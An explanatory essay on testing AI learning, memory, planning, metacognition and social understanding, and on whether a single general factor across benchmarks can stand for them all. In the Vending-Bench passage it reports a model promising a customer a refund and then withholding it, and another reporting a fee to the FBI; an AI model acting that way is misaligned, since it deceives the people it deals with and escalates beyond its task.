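Early results for Astra give another reason for caution. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and TNW reports that Astra at first scored 61 on it, the same as the model it replaced. Astra did better than that model on long knowledge-work projects and worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

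## Learning, memory, planning and social understanding

ARC-AGI-3 and most reasoning benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems. Such tests cannot show whether a system will remember next week what someone taught it today, or whether it can keep a business solvent for a year. They also tend not to measure whether a system recognizes when a task is beyond its ability, or whether it understands what people believe and want.

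In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition to produce better tests of several of these abilities. Google DeepMind ran it with Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and the results came out on June 1.

### Learning and long-term memory

Learning means taking in new knowledge or skills, and memory means keeping them for later use. Suppose an accounting firm uses a language model, and one client wants every invoice split by department. There are three places where the model could get information about invoices:

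- **Weights** are the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Developers normally fix them before release. The model knows from its weights what an invoice is, but nothing that happens at the firm changes them.
- **The context window** is all the text that the model can take into account at once. While the client's request is in the window, the model can follow it. A new conversation starts with an empty window.
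- **Stored notes** are text that the harness saves outside the model and puts back into the window later. If the harness has saved the client's request and finds it again next month, the model can follow it then too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an influential case for the importance of learning in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent about a hundred hours building small tools with language models, for example to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 on short language tasks, and they stayed at that level because they did not improve with practice as an employee would. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody learns this way, however good the instructions are. Patel did find that a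 model's suggestions got better during a long session, but the model lost this improvement when the session ended.

He concludes that companies get less out of AI than its scores suggest because people are valuable largely for what they pick up on the job. His evidence is mostly his own experience with models from early 2025. Some valuable work, such as proving mathematical theorems, needs little local knowledge, but much office work depends on unwritten preferences and exceptions, so the argument could apply to a large part of the economy.

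Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory storage by checking whether a system can recall the gist of a story, repeat a short sequence exactly after a delay, and keep following a user's correction without being reminded. GPT-4 scored zero for this ability, and so did GPT-5 two years later. Over the same period, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and the score for mathematics from 4 to 10.

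A test can easily measure a different ability from the one intended. If a tester asks about the story again in the same conversation, it may still be in the context window, so the system can answer without long-term memory. A test of learning can have the same problem. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 98 questions about invented words that required them to generalize from a few examples. If every "dax" in the examples is red and every "wug" is blue, someone who has understood the pattern will expect all the "zups" to share a color after seeing only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99 percent of the questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 86 percent.

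Six of the questions were deliberately misleading, and 17 of the 20 models answered all six incorrectly and withdrew none of their answers. Either the models share a weakness or the answer key is debatable. Cacioli presented each question separately, so no model could improve from one question to the next, and a system that kept no memories overnight could still get full marks.

### Whether notes are as good as memory

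Developers have tried to make up for the lack of learning with longer context windows and better notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a system uses its strengths to hide a weakness, which makes it look more general than it is. In their view, a long context window uses working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they think it fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

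Burnell and colleagues, who care only about what a system accomplishes, want testers to evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it, and that a score for the model alone would not represent how people use it. On this view, a system has a memory if its notes do everything that memory would do.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries, and argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended long context windows on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He suggested that the lack of learning on the job might not be a barrier, since a million tokens is as much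 as a person could read in days or weeks.

For a forecaster, the reply to Hendrycks and colleagues is right in principle, because the accounting client wants the invoices split by department and does not care where the system stored the request. But the reply only defends substitutes that work. A system that took in 20,000 words each working day, as an employee might, would fill a million-token window in less than two months and would then need a way to select what to keep. ARC Prize reports that one of the top entries in the first milestone competition for ARC-AGI-3 drops old messages before the window fills. That is fine for a short game, but an accountant may need a message from last spring.

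The quality of the substitute can matter a lot, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Notes also suit facts better than skills. An instruction such as "Split the invoices by department" fits on one line, but an experienced editor might need a book to explain how she recognizes a dull paragraph, and reading it would not give someone her skill.

A tester could avoid much of the dispute by giving a system the same job for two months and comparing its mistakes in the first and eighth weeks. If it improved as much as a new employee would, it would have the kind of learning that Patel finds missing, regardless of where it stored what it had learned.

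### Planning and pursuing a goal

Burnell and colleagues classify planning as an executive function, one of the abilities that help a system pursue a goal. Executive functions also include inhibition, which is holding back a tempting but wrong response, and the flexibility to change one's approach. These abilities should count as intelligence because an assistant can answer every question well and still fail at a job with hundreds of steps, where a bad decision in the first week limits what is possible in the tenth.

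Short questions can test some executive functions but hardly any planning. Cacioli uses 88 questions to test inhibition, switching between tasks and handling quantities in different formats. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all of them correctly, so a stronger model could not score higher.

Running a simulated business is much harder. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. A model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices, and it can save notes and search them later. Each of these steps is easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But Claude sold nothing in one of its runs. In another case, a model treated the business as closed and reported the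 continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up. A full window therefore probably does not explain the breakdowns, and a longer one would not necessarily prevent them.

In late 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in which suppliers may overcharge or deliver late and customers may demand refunds. The simulation lasts a year and again begins with $500. These are the average final bank balances for several models:

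| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6, which got all 88 of Cacioli's questions right, earned roughly an eighth of that. The model dates from February 2026 and newer ones may do much better, but the comparison shows that scores on the short questions are a poor guide to how well a model can run a business.

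The bank balance is also an imperfect measure of planning, because a model can raise it by bargaining well or by cheating. After Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximize the balance, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. This behavior is better evidence of the model's propensities than of its ability to plan.

A smaller game makes it easier to see what went wrong. Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track of the Kaggle competition, includes a farming game. On each turn, the player either gathers resources or builds a farm that will later produce them without further work. The goal changes partway through the game.

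Suppose a player can gather 2 gold a day, or spend five days building a farm that raises this to 4 gold a day. Over 20 days, gathering alone earns 40 gold, while building the farm first leaves 15 days at 4 gold each, or 60, so the player starts building. After three days, the player learns that the game will end on day 6. Gathering for the remaining three days would earn 6 gold, while finishing the farm would take two of those days and leave one day to earn 4. The player should abandon the farm, although it is more than half built.

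*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's two creators, describes a run in which Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started," and kept building. In a second game, similar to a simplified Pokémon battle, Qwen3-30B found its best matchup on the third turn, then spent about ten turns rechecking the worse ones. The rules had changed by the time it committed to a plan, and it didn't look for a new plan.

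Five people tried the games and found them trivial, which suggests that the games aren't hard to understand, but five people are far from the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues want for a human baseline. To save money, the software stops a farm game and awards a win as soon as a model switches to the right strategy. The game therefore tests the decision to switch more than the ability to carry out a plan, though models that switched correctly would almost always have won.

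The designer is also unsure whether the models performed as well as they could, since results can vary greatly with the prompt, and concedes that no evidence yet links Turn Bench scores to performance at real work. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry somewhat closer to real work, in which models schedule shifts. A program can compute the best possible schedule, so a tester can measure how far each plan falls short of it.

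### Knowing what one knows

Metacognition includes knowing how likely one is to be right. This ability should count as intelligence because an assistant that is wrong 10 percent of the time is much more useful if it can flag the answers most likely to be wrong. A system that acts without supervision also needs to know when to stop and ask for help.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For instance, it should be right about 80 percent of the time when it says it is 80 percent sure. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It says it is 90 percent sure of 60 answers, and 45 of those are right, which is only 75 percent. It says it is 60 percent sure of the other 40, and 24 of those are right, which is exactly 60 percent. Testers often take the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

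(60/100) × 15 + (40/100) × 0 = 9 percentage points.

This number, the expected calibration error, doesn't measure whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, so a good test also has to measure that. The model got 69 of the 100 answers right. If it had said "69 percent" every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told from its confidence which answers to check.

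A model may also state its confidence accurately and then ignore it. A betting game was considered for Turn Bench to get around this. Suppose a model wins $1 if its answer is right and loses $3 if it is wrong. A bet is worth taking only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent, because 0.75 × $1 equals 0.25 × $3. By varying the stakes, a tester can estimate the model's confidence from which bets it takes. This assumes that the model bets to maximize its average winnings regardless of risk, which may not be true.

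Models have often been too sure of themselves. In early 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reported that the leading models were systematically overconfident on that exam. Cacioli's results for the models of early 2026 are more mixed. After each answer in five of the six parts of his battery, he asked the model to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. His main measure is

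withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

A model that withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60 percent) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10 percent) has a gap of 50 points. If it keeps everything or withdraws everything, the gap is zero. The table shows the average gap for six of the models. The ranks are out of 19 because Cacioli left out DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers even though almost all of them were right.

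| Model | Average withdrawal gap (points) | Rank for withdrawal gap | Rank for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 14.6 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.1 | 17 | 18 |

Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Across the 12 models for which Cacioli lists both ranks, the correlation between rank for accuracy and rank for the withdrawal gap is only about −0.2, so he overstates the pattern when he calls the ranks largely inverted. The results still show that an accurate model may be poor at flagging its own mistakes.

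The individual gaps are less certain than they look, because an accurate model makes few mistakes to calculate them from. Sonnet's gap on the 88 questions about executive functions was 93 points, but it got 97.7 percent of them right, so it made only two mistakes and apparently withdrew both answers. That gap accounts for almost half of Sonnet's five-part average and helps to put it first. Cacioli also ran each model only once.

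Larger models were not consistently better at this. On the questions designed to test calibration, the gap grew with size across three versions of GPT-5.4, from 17.1 to 27.7 points, and stayed about the same in Google's Gemma family. It shrank from 30.1 to 11.2 points across three Qwen models, but the largest of these was built for coding, so size may not be the reason.

The sixth part of the battery that Cacioli developed for the Kaggle competition asks models to choose between answering alone, taking a hint and declining to answer. A right answer earns full credit without a hint and half credit with one, while declining earns a quarter. Sonnet chose to answer alone 98.6 percent of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust its behavior to its confidence. But taking a hint can raise the expected score only when the model's confidence in answering correctly alone is below 50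 percent. Sonnet averaged 91 percent of the available credit, so answering alone was usually the right choice. Harder questions would better test whether it asks for help when it needs it.

GAUGE, a benchmark that won one of the competition's four $25,000 grand prizes, tests the same connection between confidence and behavior. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), eight models took its three-stage test in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The test checks how well they judge their own confidence and whether they decline to answer when unsure. The announcement gives no scores.

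*MIRROR* (2026) measured this gap between knowing and doing in 16 models. On tasks that required them to act, it reports that the models failed silently about 56 percent of the time without external constraints. Adding constraints reduced these failures by 76 percent according to one of the paper's summaries and 62 percent according to another. Even the lower figure would mean that a company could prevent many mistakes by deciding in advance what a model may do alone, without waiting for a model that knows its limits.

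Models may also misjudge their own reasoning even when the answer is right. *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses 200 questions to test whether a model can tell which conditions in a problem mattered to its solution. For example, a model might count Ana's apples correctly but then say that bruises on some of them affected the count. The benchmark treats this as the model's poor monitoring of its own thinking. The model may also be making up a plausible account afterwards, as people often do when asked for their reasons.

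nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints from an online forum that one of the competition's grand-prize entries, not GAUGE, was obviously written by AI. The article gives little evidence beyond the complaints, and a badly written entry can still contain a good test. But winning a prize doesn't prove that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

### Understanding other people

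Social understanding should count for much the same reason as planning, since almost every job involves other people. A nurse has to notice that a patient has misunderstood the instructions, and a manager has to guess why someone has stopped speaking in meetings. The same understanding could also help a system persuade or deceive people. Most tests focus on theory of mind, usually through a story about a character who holds a false belief.

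In one such story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. A child who says that Sam expects popcorn has confused what is true with what Sam believes. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave models 40 tasks of this kind. To pass a task, a model had to get eight versions of the story right. In some versions, the character's belief was true, so a model that always answered with the label would fail. GPT-4 passed 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

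Tomer Ullman had already shown that theory-of-mind tests can easily mislead. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that Sam believed it held chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average score, because a system that understood beliefs would know that people can see into a transparent bag.

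This is the base-nine problem again, in a test where contamination is especially likely. Psychologists have used false-belief stories since the 1980s, and thousands of articles and textbooks repeat them. Kosinski's eight versions partly address this, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. But each new variation shows only that a model can handle that variation, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

Cacioli's 116 social questions cover more than the popcorn story does. Some are about what one character thinks another believes, and others are about irony or what a speaker implies without saying. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models got about 95 percent right overall. They did much worse on questions about implications that a speaker can cancel. For example, "Some of the guests left" usually implies that others stayed, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did". Most of the leading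 models got only 50 to 62 percent of these questions right, while Gemini 3 Flash got 88 percent. This weakness is not visible in the overall score, which also includes questions about how children learn new words. A model could answer those well without understanding much about people.

A model may also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use this when answering other questions about them. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a closed can of moldy potato chips in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Across the stories, GPT-4o nearly always identified what the characters were aware of, but it predicted their actions correctly only 49.5 percent of the time and judged correctly whether the actions were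 reasonable 15.3 percent of the time. These figures rose to 93.5 and 94.7 percent when the researchers reminded the model of its first answer and instructed it to consider what the character knew.

In Mary's case, the model had the knowledge but needed a prompt to apply it. Whether that counts as social understanding depends on what the system is for. A program that marks exam answers can include the reminder in every prompt, but one that deals with customers has to notice without a reminder when a customer doesn't know something.

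Small changes can also affect how models answer questions that aren't social. In November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability* introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary questions in text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one question, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the questions vary slightly. Google reports significant progress over the previous six months. A theory-of-mind benchmark could use the same scoring rule and give credit for the popcorn story only if the model also answered the transparent-bag version correctly.

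Even a model that passed every version would only have shown that it can interpret a story. Burnell and colleagues' definition of social cognition also requires responding appropriately. A written story gives the reader most of the relevant information, whereas a nurse has to notice a patient's confusion without a narrator describing it, decide whether to mention it, and find words that won't embarrass him.

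## Whether one ability can stand for the rest

Testing whether an AI system improves over two months on a job takes two months, while a set of reasoning puzzles takes about an hour. If systems that scored well on reasoning also reliably had good memory, planning and social understanding, a forecaster could skip most of the slow tests. These abilities are correlated in people, strongly enough that schools and employers rely on short reasoning tests. Researchers have begun to check whether the same is true of AI systems by comparing models' scores across tests, as they would with human test takers.

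### Why a reasoning test works for people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of mental tests and many populations. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general ability, and psychologists still call the general factor *g*.

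A small invented example shows how they find it. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a thousand people and gets these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| **Vocabulary** | | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| **Memory** | | | 0.35 |

If one factor accounts for the whole table, each test has its own correlation with that factor, which psychologists call its loading. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. So 0.72 is the loading of reasoning times that of vocabulary, 0.63 is reasoning times memory, and 0.56 is vocabulary times memory. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the last leaves the loading of reasoning squared:

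(0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81.

Reasoning therefore has a loading of 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for memory and 0.5 for speed. Real correlations never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the loadings that fit them best.

The squares of the four loadings average 0.55, so the factor accounts for 55 percent of the differences in people's scores. Principal component analysis, a related method that also counts some of the variation specific to each test, would give about 65 percent for the same table. For real tests, the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

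Reasoning has the highest loading in the invented table, so it is the best choice for someone who can give only one test. But it is still a rough guide to the other abilities. Based on its squared correlations, it accounts for about half of the differences in vocabulary and only a fifth of the differences in speed.

Caemmerer and colleagues (2020) combined several intelligence tests and found fluid reasoning so close to the general factor, *g*, that they could not distinguish the two statistically. Other psychologists have evidence that crystallized knowledge is closer. The usefulness of *g* is less disputed. *Survey of opinions on the primacy of g and social consequences* (Reeve and Charles, 2008) found that experts on mental abilities agreed that *g* at least predicts important outcomes in life.

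### Correlation without a single ability

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests could correlate in this way even if there were no general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random selection of them. The reasoning test uses 81, the vocabulary test 64, the memory test 49 and the speed test 25. Reasoning and vocabulary will have about 52 processes in common, which is 81 percent of 64. If all the processes matter equally, the correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

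52 / √(81 × 64) = 52 / 72 = 0.72.

The other five correlations also match the table. A psychologist therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone whether people differ in one general ability or in a hundred small ones.

Two newer theories also do without a general ability. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning then helps her guess what new words mean. Over the years, abilities that started out unrelated become correlated. According to process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, most mental tests require a few of the same processes, such as controlling one's attention, so a weakness in those processes lowers scores on many tests. Reasoning tests depend on them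 most.

Krakauer calls the statistical pattern psychometric *g* and the supposed ability behind it psychological *g*. An employer testing job applicants can ignore the difference, because the applicants resemble the people whose scores psychologists used to calculate the correlations. The difference matters much more for a machine. If the correlations among people come from how children grow up, or from which processes the human brain reuses, there is little reason to expect them in a machine, which has a different structure and no childhood.

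### Models as test takers

The method carries over easily to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed how 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 did on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. (Ryan Burnell later led the work on Google DeepMind's framework.) The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which together accounted for 82 percent of the differences between models:

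- **Comprehension**, such as answering questions about a passage.
- **Language modeling**, which is predicting the next piece of a text.
- **Reasoning**, including mathematics and finding patterns in symbols.

The reasoning factor correlated at 0.51 with comprehension and 0.22 with language modeling. With so few models, the true correlation with language modeling could be zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modeling. A reasoning score would therefore have been a poor guide to how well these models predicted text.

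The factor's name also describes it imperfectly. A test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions had some of the highest loadings on it, while two tests of deduction had low ones. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell, Hao and colleagues expected from such a small sample. They repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples and again found three factors.

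Studies with more models have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used public results for 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They sorted 12 benchmarks into four broad abilities taken from research on people. According to Krakauer, a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the differences. They also found a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the differences among 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76 on that factor.

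The one-factor and three-factor results disagree less than they seem to. If 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, their first principal component must account for at least 58 percent of the differences in scores. The 2023 results therefore also contain a large general component, which the researchers' method divided among three correlated factors. *ADELE technical blog*, which explains a method discussed below, attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can find only the abilities its tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence.

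Ilić and Gignac doubt that their general factor is intelligence. They prefer to call it artificial general achievement, because it resembles crystallized knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning. If they are right, a model with a high score has absorbed a great deal of material, but the score is much weaker evidence that it can solve problems unlike anything in that material.

Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI itself as what the performances of different AI systems have in common. That fits how psychologists use *g*, but it may mislead a forecaster because a factor describes how systems differ from one another. A hundred very weak models could produce a strong general factor if some were consistently slightly better than others, even though none of them would count as AGI.

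### Why scores rise together

Two abilities can be correlated across AI models because newer models tend to be better at both. Similarly, if a researcher tests children aged 5 to 15, those who know more words may also run faster, because both improve with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might disappear. Almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2020 on almost any task, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason for some of the high correlations in its data.

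Krakauer measured how much the effect matters. He took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions from many subjects
- GSM8K, grade-school word problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions

The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the differences in models' scores on the five benchmarks. (It would have accounted for at least 20 percent even if the benchmarks had been unrelated.) A second analysis fitted a line to the rise in scores on each benchmark over time, and compared only how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77 percent, so much of the general factor remains among models of the same age.

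Size still matters after removing the date. The larger models in the 2023 study did better on all three factors, with correlations between size and performance from 0.49 to 0.70. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reached a similar conclusion in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), using about 100 public models. A few underlying capabilities could describe the models' performance, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into those capabilities.

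When a common cause such as more computation improves every ability, scores tend to rise together, so a forecaster can still use reasoning as a proxy for the rest. The proxy fails when developers find a way to improve reasoning by itself, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be one such way. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3, which at first came with no gain on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, could be an example of reasoning improving by itself.

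Krakauer looked for signs of such a split by dividing the models into periods. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 80 percent in the following half year. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the share fell to 64 percent. But that last figure is based on four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. When he added models to the sample one at a time, the share stayed above 90 percent.

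He also subtracted the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as evidence that general ability had been hiding specialized ones. The average is weak evidence for that. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, subtracting the factor makes each model's remaining scores sum to roughly zero, so the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with difficult science questions, and grade-school mathematics with programming. Even two mathematics benchmarks can therefore be related to different abilities.

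Two more features of these samples make the correlations look more certain than they are. First, many of the models are closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Of the 29 in the 2023 study, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and public collections contain many slightly altered copies of the same model. Second, models from different companies train on much of the same internet text. If that text contains plenty of algebra and chemistry, models that learn it well will be good at both, even if the two have little to do with each other.

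The tests are also similar. Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of short, text-only mathematics, programming and exam questions. None of them tests long-term memory, planning over months or recognizing what a person in a conversation is feeling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the strong factor it finds as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so it offers a new set of more basic tests.

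A broader set of benchmarks would not completely solve the problem. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in scores, so if every model scores zero on long-term memory storage, it will miss the ability that the models most clearly lack. In tests of people, it likewise misses abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering at noon what they ate for breakfast.

### One number for every model

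Epoch AI openly relies on the general factor. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median correlation of 0.73 between how any two benchmarks ranked models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one task therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of task almost as well as on a task of the same kind.

This led the organization to create the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts all models on one scale. Epoch AI started with nearly 40 benchmarks and has since added others, including seven in July 2026, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which says how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

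expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 8 percent, GPT-5 50 percent and Astra 85 percent. With a slope of 0.3, Astra would score 99 percent, which would saturate the benchmark.

The index is useful for comparing models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 and Astra may share no informative benchmark, because tests that were hard in 2023 are now trivial, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks connects them. However, the index gives each model only one number, so it can't show whether a model has improved more at some abilities than at others. A model that improved enormously at mathematics and nothing else would just score somewhat higher.

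Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis to see what one number leaves out. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on the second, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at tasks that require them to act on their own, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Even if the second component is real, it only slightly changes a ranking of models that is mostly the same across benchmarks.

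Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take another approach with a method called ADELE. They rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A question about contract law might require a lot of knowledge but very little reasoning, so failing it barely lowers a model's reasoning score.

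ADELE's scales rate what each question demands, so adding other models to the sample does not change a model's score. Factor analysis lacks this stability because its factors depend on the sample. ADELE's results still depend on which demands its designers thought of and whether they rated the questions correctly. The results also omit any ability that no question requires.

### What one score would have said about GPT-5

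Hendrycks and colleagues warn directly against using reasoning as a stand-in. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning, their name for fluid reasoning, strongly predict how people do on other mental tests, but they note that this does not necessarily hold for AI. They therefore do not treat it as a strong proxy for a system's overall intelligence. Since they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine, they give each of their ten the same weight. These are the scores they published in 2025, in points out of 10:

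| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

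A test of reasoning alone would have given GPT-4 0 percent, far below its total score, and GPT-5 70 percent, well above its total. The error is worse when measuring progress, because reasoning rose by 70 percentage points between the two models while the total rose by 30. Testing a different ability would not have been safer, since GPT-5 would have scored 100 percent on mathematics alone and 0 percent on long-term memory storage alone.

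Two models are far too few to calculate a correlation, and the scores are coarse. Hendrycks and colleagues award many points only when a system passes a threshold. For deduction, the threshold is 86 percent on a benchmark of logic questions, which is about the human level. For induction, they use Raven's matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. A system gets nothing if it does worse than the average person, one point if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures, so induction is worth up to four points.

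GPT-4's zero therefore means only that it passed none of the thresholds; it may still have had some ability to reason. GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which requires a solver to sort cards by an unstated rule and notice when the rule changes. The testers used GPT-5's "Auto" setting, which adjusts how long the model reasons, so a setting that always reasoned at length might have scored higher. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which these scores do not cover.

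### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up the ten scores assumes that a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean limits how far it can, because it multiplies the ten scores, each as a fraction of 1, and takes the tenth root of the product. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, so its geometric mean is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero.

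GPT-5's geometric mean of 0 percent is harsh for a system that does very well at mathematics, and it is also unstable. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for storage instead of 0, with its other scores unchanged, its total would have risen from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 54 percent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and uses a family of averages that includes both of the ones above:

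*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores as fractions of 1, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = ½ one averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives GPT-5 49 percent. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and for negative values the weakest abilities count even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7. (He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference.)

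The 24 percent depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Zeros would reduce much of the calculation to zero, so Fourati replaces them with 0.000001. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, when the true value is zero. If he had used 0.001 instead, the geometric mean would have been about 31 percent. There is no basis for choosing between these replacements, because GPT-5 showed no memory in the test.

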